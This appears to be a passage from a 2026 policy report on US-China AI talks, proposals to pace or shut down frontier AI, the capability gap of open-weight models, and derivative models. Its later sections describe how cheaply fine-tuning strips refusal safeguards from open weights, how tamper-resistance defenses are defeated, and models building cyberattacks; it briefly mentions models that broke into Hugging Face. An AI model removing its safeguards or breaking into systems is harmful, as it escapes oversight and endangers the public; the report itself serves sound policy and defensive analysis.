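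Chinese leaders speak of losing control of AI as a real risk. At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi called on the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA, had told Forlini in September that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. But Triolo thought any agreement was "a long way" off, because the two governments had not even agreed on which models to test, how to test them, or what role governments should play.

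Beijing gives up little when Xi expresses concern. China gains standing abroad by calling for cooperation that Washington is likely to refuse, so the speeches alone can't show what Beijing would give up. Its response to a specific offer would be better evidence, but neither president has publicly made an offer that would slow AI down.

### From the September summit to Shenzhen

Officials from the two countries discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, did not expect a treaty, but it had urged the two sides to use the session to share their fears about losing control of AI and begin discussing its pace.

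The state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September and produced two agreements on AI. The governments would hold a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both sides confirmed this, though the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called it an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

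Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks are specifically about AI that far surpasses people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing's statement kept "artificial intelligence".

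Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthrough at the summit, although some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. The incident channel resembles the secure lines in the staged version of the MIRI treaty. It is useful but modest, and does not oblige either government to act on a call.

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. The day before, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) described American chip controls as part of the background to Xi's offer. Washington then tightened those controls just before the meeting. Trump and Xi still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence,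 though Trump said they had not gone into a specific definition.

On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed, among other things, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The promise restricts how armed forces use AI but would not shut down any models. It would also be very hard to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a computer's recommendation or merely approved it.

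Both announcements came from the presidents' meeting. It is unclear whether the separate dialogue planned for November took place or produced any agreement. EconoTimes reports that Trump also spoke in Shenzhen against global rules that might constrain AI, which makes it harder to see what the guardrails could require.

The table compares the steps on Amodei's ladder, and a shutdown, with what governments and companies had done by early December.

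| Possible agreement | Type of limit | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on particular uses | Limit on use | The presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions |
| Tests before release | Condition on release | In September the two governments had no common view of what to test or how |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Pacing | Anthropic adopted a short wait of its own |
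| Full pacing or a pause | Pacing or a halt | Trump publicly rejected a slowdown in September |
| Switching off existing models | Shutdown | Neither Amodei's ladder nor the summit announcements included it |

### Anthropic slows down a little

Amodei gave figures for the proposal in his second essay, published on 30 November. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

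These are real sacrifices for a company in a race, and Anthropic made them without waiting for China, but they are small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Anthropic has slowed from 90 to about 85 kilometres per hour when it ought to stop the car. Amodei never promised to stop.

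In the second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. He might think such a freeze worth having but impossible to arrange. That would explain "infeasible", but it explains "undesirable" less well, unless he meant a pause by the democracies alone. Either way, he wants Beijing to agree before any pause, and Beijing objects to the terms he has proposed.

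### Is political will the only thing missing?

The events of 2026 give some support to Choussat and Khoja's view that a slowdown needs only a political decision. The presidents met three times and agreed on an incident channel within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in becoming a political issue. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, questions the common assumption that cooperation with Beijing is impossible. She points out that American companies cite China as the reason they can't slow down, while the strongest pressure on them seems to come from one another.

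A simple deal might also need little trust. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from before Xi's visit, suggests limiting how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. Large data centres are hard to hide, so neither side could gain much by cheating, and the deal's A would be small. The post argues that even this crude limit would delay self-improving AI, which depends on huge additions of computing power. It also suggests that Trump could treat such a deal as his equivalent of Nixon's visit to China.

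However, governments' incentives partly explain why they lack the will. They think they would have to give up too much in a deal, or that the danger is too small to justify one. Smith argues that advocates must first make both American sceptics and China properly afraid. In the model, that means persuading them that H is large. A frightening incident could persuade them quickly, as the break-in seems to have persuaded Amodei.

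The argument also supports pacing much more strongly than a shutdown. A limit on new data centres would leave every existing model available to its customers. Governments willing to accept that limit might still refuse to switch off models that their companies and armed forces use every day.

### Does distrust rule out a deal?

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown is possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" given the state of the world. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave it "zero chance" in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. He saw Musk, who he thought would never slow down, as a bigger obstacle than China. Musk has since said he supports the idea, but that is weak evidence against Giansiracusa's prediction.

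The best evidence of distrust is what the governments do between friendly meetings. Tightening controls just before a summit signals to a rival that a government still intends to win. The Shenzhen meeting was warm, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test the improved relationship.

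Bauschard adds the more dangerous possibility that if Beijing believed American companies were about to gain an overwhelming lead, it might act before the lead became permanent, for instance against Taiwan. Beijing could see a deal that Washington considered a safe way to stay ahead as its last chance to catch up.

Even so, the two governments could still reach an agreement while distrusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties because they distrusted each other and could check compliance. How much distrust matters depends on how quickly each side would discover cheating and how much harm cheating could do before then. Distrust is therefore a smaller obstacle to a halt in very large training runs than to a long shutdown, because hidden copies are hard to find. It would matter least if both governments wanted to stop an escaped model.

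### Second place and the threat of trade pressure

A third view is that Beijing has good reasons to refuse a deal, but that the United States may be able to change them. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling", using trade as pressure, to bring about a mutual deal.

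In the illustrative numbers, a deal that holds is worth 60 to each side when r is 0.2. If Beijing thinks that carrying on gives it a chance of overtaking the United States, and values that chance at 70, it will refuse the deal unless refusing would also lose it more than 10 in trade. A penalty could also help keep a deal in force. When r is 0.5, cheating brings 5 more than complying. A penalty above 5 would remove the temptation if inspectors caught every violation, and one above 10 would do so if they caught half.

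The threat has to be credible, and China can retaliate. Wu notes that Beijing responded to American tariffs last year by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many advanced industries need, and that Washington was still trying to get shipments back to normal in September. A trade war that hurt both sides equally might not change Beijing's mind. The United States has also used some of its leverage already, by tightening chip controls before Shenzhen without getting a pacing deal in return. The threat would work only if Washington kept the pressure off once Beijing agreed.

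Washington could instead offer to relax the controls as part of a deal. That would answer the complaint about second place, but Amodei wants the controls to stay whatever China agrees to, because he thinks a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. Anyone who shares that view can bargain only with threats. Finding limits that China could accept and that Washington believed would not let China overtake it may be harder than finding the right penalty.

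China objects to pacing because it would stay behind while both countries kept running their models. If everyone switched off closed frontier models instead, the United States would lose the most until the restart, because Chinese open-weight models could stay in use. Beijing might therefore find a shutdown easier to accept than pacing, and Washington would probably be the one to refuse.

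## How capable and how widely used downloadable models are

If developers switched off every closed frontier model, the strongest AI left would be the best downloadable model. In early December 2026 that was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On one general index it scores as high as the best closed model of three months earlier, but on other tests open-weight models have been as much as ten months behind closed ones. This delay, called the capability gap, limits how much AI capability a shutdown can remove.

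### Working out the gap

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates an open-weight model's lag behind closed models as D − T, where D is the model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well.

Raschka applies the same rule to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the gap at release was 64 days. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

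Closed models improve in jumps, so an open-weight model that is only a few months behind can be much less capable. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its general index. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, also differ by 8 points.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an earlier model that Moonshot released in April 2026, 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, so the gap is five months. But Epoch AI's error range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would make the gap over eight months, because GPT-5 was already ahead in August 2025, while a score at the top would mean that no closed model had yet caught up with Kimi. The errors in different models' scores are probably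 correlated, so the real uncertainty is smaller than this range suggests. Even so, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months in October 2025, and a change from three months to four is too small to show that open-weight models were falling behind.

### One model, five gaps

The measured capability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which attracted many users during the June suspension, depends heavily on the test. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US government's standards institute (NIST), measured it in *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The first row below is yaroslavvb's calculation.

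| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| General ability, US government tests | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| Hacking, US government tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| Hacking, single tasks, UK government tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
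| Hacking, whole networks, UK government tests | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

All five rows describe the same file of weights, so the differences come from the tests.

The two British results suggest that open-weight models lag further on long tasks than on short ones. AISI's single tasks each call for one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Its simulated networks, called cyber ranges, require a model to plan and carry out a whole attack. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

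Open-weight models also seem weaker at ordinary office work. When Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and building data tools, the closed models did best on the well-defined tasks, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, likewise finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores.

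The measured gap depends even more on whether the test questions are public. One comparison covers 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. Each benchmark has a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and the gap is the number of months between the first closed model to cross a threshold and the first open one. It is four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Open-weight developers may have left public test questions in their training data, or tuned their models to do well on that kind of question. In Interconnects' view, Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American ones do, because a reputation for keeping up helps them raise money and win users.

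The figure from private benchmarks may overstate the gap, though. Testers often run Chinese models through independent hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Closed developers have also had access to some of the private questions. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of one mathematics benchmark, which could have raised its scores and made the gap look longer.

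A model can also nearly match its top rivals in one field and trail far behind them in another. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, scored 88.3 on a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although most of the scores Mozilla compares come from the developers themselves. In hacking, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American government assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack.

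### Different clocks

Some of the disagreement has nothing to do with ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares models using a hacking version of Epoch AI's index. In October the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 160 points. That put it between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and two April models, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). By then the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

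Barry counts back from October, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in late August. The gap is between four and five months if counted from that release, as in yaroslavvb's formula. That is close to AISI's lower figure, so the two organisations disagree less than their headlines suggest.

The sources also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. AISI measured gaps of six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025, and four to seven months by July 2026. yaroslavvb finds that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and has more recently been roughly two to three and a half months. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, however, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has widened since. Raschka's figures for major releases rose from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. Planning a shutdown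 around a gap of three to ten months is safer than relying on any trend.

The gap in the newest government test falls inside that range. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to its trusted partners in June, five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same, while the hacking ability of downloadable models has risen.

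### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these estimates count time from a closed model's release, either to the public or to selected customers. Developers have working models before then. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to everyone else on 13 October, and must have been running it internally for some time before that. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the scores on the index earlier with private models.

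The published gap runs from a closed model's release to the date people can download a comparable open-weight model. It understates the true gap because it leaves out the time closed developers use a model before releasing it. If they typically do so for two months, the true gap is two months longer. Open-weight developers also hold models back, as Moonshot did when it offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October before publishing the weights, but the published gap already includes that delay.

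Outsiders don't know how long that delay is. It matters only if the shutdown covers internal use. If the developers stop serving customers but keep running their unreleased models, they keep all their capability, and only the public is set back, by the published gap between closed and downloadable models.

### How far back a shutdown would go

If developers had switched off every closed model on 3 December, the best AI available to anyone would have dropped to its 1 September level on Raschka's index. In hacking, it would have dropped to about its June level, based on AISI's comparison with Mythos 5.

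How long it stayed there would depend on the open-weight developers. If they also stopped improving their models, the setback would last as long as the deal. If they continued at their recent pace, they would make up the lost ground within months. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro a little over three months after Kimi K3. AI would then keep improving, only a few months later than it otherwise would have. Keeping the closed models off for another year would lengthen that delay only if the open-weight developers improved their models more slowly than the closed developers would have.

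Open-weight developers might well progress more slowly after a shutdown of closed models. They have less computing power, and they would no longer have new closed models to learn from through distillation. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble as early as the end of 2026, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. But *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that DeepSeek was trying to raise $7.4 billion. A shutdown would also send these developers many new customers.

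### New dangers and old ones

A setback of a few months helps a lot against some dangers and not at all against others. The history of AI models' ability to build a complete cyberattack without human help illustrates this difference.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) identifies Claude Mythos Preview as the first model with sophisticated cyber capabilities. Anthropic announced it in April and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September, Fasano and colleagues were warning that GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI's own experiment supports the warning. Firefox's programmers publish fixes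 before the updates reach users, which gives attackers time to study them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

A shutdown in May would therefore have kept this skill from nearly everyone until late August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. A shutdown in September would have left it with anyone who had downloaded that model, while taking Anthropic's and OpenAI's stronger models away from defenders. The skill has also become cheap. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in AISI's December tests. If Washington's June order had still been in force in November, it would have kept Mythos 5 from foreigners who could download a model that matched it,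 at least on these ranges.

A danger that appears only in the newest closed models would leave governments some time to act. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. If the next closed model could, and governments judged that too dangerous, the measurements above suggest they would probably have three to ten months before an open-weight model caught up. A shutdown would have to start early in that period to gain much of it. The MIRI draft treaty allows 120 days just to register chips, which is longer than Kimi's gap on Raschka's index.

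In the previous section's model of incentives, r is the share of the harm that would continue despite the deal. It is close to 0 when only the newest closed models are dangerous, and approaches 1 when open-weight models can already do the same damage. A deal therefore does less against any particular danger as open-weight models catch up. By the time a danger is familiar enough to persuade both governments to act, downloadable models may already pose it.

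### Who uses open-weight models

Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, were open-weight, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek overtook Google in the number of requests there on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

Businesses, however, are far less likely to pay for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models than to pay Anthropic or OpenAI. Ramp, a company that tracks what its business customers pay for, found that 6.1% of those buying AI in July paid for such platforms, up from 4.5% in January. By Ramp's count, 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Nolan adds that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

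Both sets of figures can be right. OpenRouter counts tokens, and cheap models attract automated work that uses a lot of them. Its users are also mainly developers who like to switch between models. Ramp counts paying companies, so a firm that sends one request counts as much as one that sends a billion. Neither source covers people who download the weights and run them on their own machines.

Private copies, which OpenRouter's figures don't include, matter most for a shutdown. Governments can find the commercial hosts that handle OpenRouter's traffic and order them to stop, but a private copy produces no bill and no public statistics. Marketplace usage is therefore a poor guide to how many copies would survive, since a model that few people use could still be on thousands of disks.

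The usage figures are more helpful for judging how easily customers could switch. In a survey of developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach finished products. Developers most often complained about the cost of computing, and only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but it also published the results that were unfavorable to them.

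Many customers don't need frontier models. In the Ramp data, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Thomson Reuters has moved document-review work from Claude to its own model, built from Alibaba's Qwen. For companies like these, a gap of three or even ten months may not matter. It matters more for demanding work, such as difficult professional tasks. Mozilla found Fable 5 well ahead of Kimi K3 on an expert-graded test of such tasks.

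### Developers outside both countries

A deal between Washington and Beijing could bind Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon, but several developers elsewhere also publish weights. The best known is France's Mistral. In Epoch AI's data, the November 2024 version of Mistral Large 2 was about as good as the best closed models of five months earlier. Mistral offered its 2025 Medium 3 model only as a service, however. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) includes releases from early 2026 by Canada's Cohere and India's Sarvam, whose larger model has 105 billion weights. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

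None of these developers led the open-weight field in 2026. Nolan cites a Hugging Face finding that the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese laboratory in almost every month of the year. A two-country deal that stopped new Chinese releases would therefore slow the field considerably at first. Existing copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain in circulation, so a French or Indian model would add to what people could do only if it was better than Kimi overall or at something dangerous.

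The slowdown might not last. Interconnects argues that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with serving it to many users, and predicts that if the United States banned open models above a certain size, another country would eventually train and release them. If the United States and China shut down the world's best AI, other governments would have a strong reason to fund such models. Their developers could start by downloading Kimi and training it further.

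## How fine-tuning and distillation spread capabilities

A French or Indian developer that trained Kimi further would make a derivative model, one built by modifying another model's weights. Derivatives add to the copies that would survive a shutdown. Developers can also use distillation, which means training their own models on another model's answers, without access to its weights. How much a shutdown would slow open-weight developers depends partly on how heavily they rely on distillation.

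### What each kind of derivative keeps

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and trained, compressed or merged them. Borrowing only the design or the code doesn't count. The weights hold the results of the first, expensive stage of training, which the maker of a derivative gets for free.

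| Kind of derivative | What its maker does | What it usually keeps | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Trains the model further on new examples | Most general knowledge and skill | Skills the new examples don't exercise, and some safeguards |
| Merged | Blends the weights of related models | The shared base and part of each parent's extra training | Some of each parent's speciality |
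| Compressed | Stores each weight less precisely | Nearly all behaviour, including refusals | Some accuracy, especially under heavy compression |
| Stripped | Removes the tendency to refuse requests | Most knowledge and skill | Refusals, and sometimes some performance |

Fine-tuning preserves much of what a model can do because it changes the weights very little. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research showing that a model's weights, treated as one long list of numbers, barely change direction during fine-tuning. Some developers publish a complete set of fine-tuned weights, while others publish an adapter, a small file of changes that works only with the original model.

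Compression changes the weights even less. Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, normally takes up about 15 gigabytes. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4.4-gigabyte version with the original, on a scale where 1 means the two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. The compressed copy scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The score measures how similar the weights are, not the models' abilities, but a copy that close to the original will usually behave much like it.

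Merging is mostly averaging. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model, B. One adds the changes D₁, perhaps for coding, and the other adds D₂, perhaps for medicine. A merge that gives the first model a share *a* has the weights

a(B + D₁) + (1 − a)(B + D₂) = B + aD₁ + (1 − a)D₂

Merging keeps the base model intact but weakens each speciality. It needs no training data and very little computing power, although people merge models far less often than they fine-tune or compress them.

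### Counting the descendants

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives in several generations. Granite has 18 direct descendants: 5 fine-tunes and 13 compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own. Compressed copies usually have none because people make them to run a model, not to develop it further.

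The largest families are much bigger. Constellation Research quotes these figures from an August 2026 Hugging Face report. The Meta figures are approximate because the report gives them only as ratios to Qwen's.

| Original models | Derivatives on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | 151,448 |
| Google | 82,506 |
| Meta, all models | About 58,000 |
| Meta, Llama only | About 32,000 |

Developers added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's count, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba may be including models on its own distribution site, ModelScope, that Hugging Face doesn't host. The count also depends on what qualifies as a derivative. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it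 included every model with a Qwen tag.

Researchers trace most derivatives through a label on the model's page that names its parent. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and its label names one of about 1,500 models the report tracks. It leaves out copies repackaged for home computers. By this stricter method, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

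The label naming a model's parent is optional, and nobody checks it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent. Their tool identifies a model's parent by downloading a small sample of the weights and comparing it with samples from 37 well-known base models. In a test on 15 models with documented histories, it found the right parent for all 13 that had one in the test's list and made no false matches. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Inspectors could use such a tool to recognise a renamed copy on a public site, but deliberately disguising the weights may defeat it, and it can't examine a file on a private disk.

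These counts are a poor measure of how much dangerous capability is in circulation. Many entries are the same model in another format. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to one popular compressed format, only 54 of them by Qwen's own team. Lambert and Brand found that small models, those with fewer than 10 billion weights, account for about three-quarters of downloads. Moonshot's Kimi K3, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion. Governments planning a shutdown would care about the descendants of perhaps a dozen very capable models, and none of these sources counts those separately.

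Laufer and colleagues compared about 320,000 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licence differed in 15% of them. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to looser ones, sometimes apparently against the parent's terms. Documentation also shrank by about half from parent to derivative. A developer's restrictions on its weights may therefore disappear within one or two generations of derivatives, even if nobody set out to break them.

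### How cheaply safeguards come off

Ordinary fine-tuning for harmless purposes can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which this happened, and standard tests often failed to reveal the change.

Deliberately removing safeguards is cheap. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-weight Llama model to about 1% for less than $200, using a single accelerator. The model kept its general performance on two standard benchmarks. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, with the safeguards removed, and that Hugging Face hosts thousands of such models. Most users therefore don't need to remove the safeguards themselves.

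In a pilot study for CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US military academy at West Point, Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, put harmful requests to 27 models, including two whose safeguards had been removed. He collected nearly 2,500 responses. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27, models fully refused only 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they gave a warning and then answered anyway. Two stripped models are a very small sample, and a model that complies may still give a wrong answer. The results also suggest that many models have weak safeguards even when nobody has removed them.

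It is less clear how much ability the largest models keep once their safeguards are stripped. Hadley notes that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals, and that the process becomes harder and less predictable as models grow. Researchers have stripped Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, but in July Hadley knew of no public evidence on whether the process would work on the newest and largest models. The question may hardly matter for hacking, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks when British and American testers examined it.

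Hadley wants developers to try removing the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the results, and knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, it tested the model by fine-tuning it for malicious tasks, and released it after concluding that it was no more dangerous than models already available. That standard becomes easier to meet each time another developer releases a capable model.

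### Protection built into the weights

A filter that checks a model's answers is useless on a downloaded copy, because the user can switch it off. Researchers have therefore tried to build protection into the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews two main approaches: leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and training the model to resist later changes.

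The idea behind filtering is that it is easier never to teach a model something than to make it forget. The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of about 7 billion weights from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. The protection lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier kinds of protection could withstand, and the models' other abilities did not suffer. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

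The protection had a large gap, because the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it into the request, as a search tool would. Casper and colleagues also report mixed results elsewhere. An attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss proved ineffective. Filtering seems to last best when developers remove a whole field of science, and to be much less effective for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate harmful skills from closely related useful ones, such as hacking from cyber defence.

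Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large-scale test of that question. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filter removed about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

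A likely reason is that breaking into software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it, and no developer would filter those out of a product it sells to programmers. The filtered model still performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in the British government's December tests. Moonshot's unmodified model scored 81%, but someone who has the weights could train it on the kind of material that Moonshot removed.

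The other approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for a harmful purpose, measures how far the simulated attacker gets, and adjusts the weights so that the next attempt gets less far. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained this way could withstand hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attack could defeat this defense and others like it, and warned that tests can easily make such defenses look stronger than they are. Kuo, Yadav and Smith reached a similar conclusion in a May 2026 paper, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

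Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them slow and expensive. That could still be worth doing, since an added cost of a few million dollars would stop most criminals, though not a government. Petropoulos and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss the idea. However, developers have to build in either kind of protection before release, so neither can help with weights that people have already downloaded.

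### Why old weights can improve

A model can become more capable after its release. Later developers may have better training examples, better ways of using the model and better software to connect it to, all of which can draw out abilities that the original testers did not find.

In one well-documented case, fine-tuning nearly doubled an open-weight model's score on a mathematics competition for about $20 in computing. Alibaba released the model, Qwen2.5-32B, in September 2024, when developers had not yet learned how to make open models reason at length before answering. Four months later, in the *s1* experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 accelerators, or about seven accelerator-hours. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the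 original model solved 8 and the fine-tuned one solved 15. The fine-tuned model solved 17 when the researchers made it continue reasoning at points where it would have stopped early.

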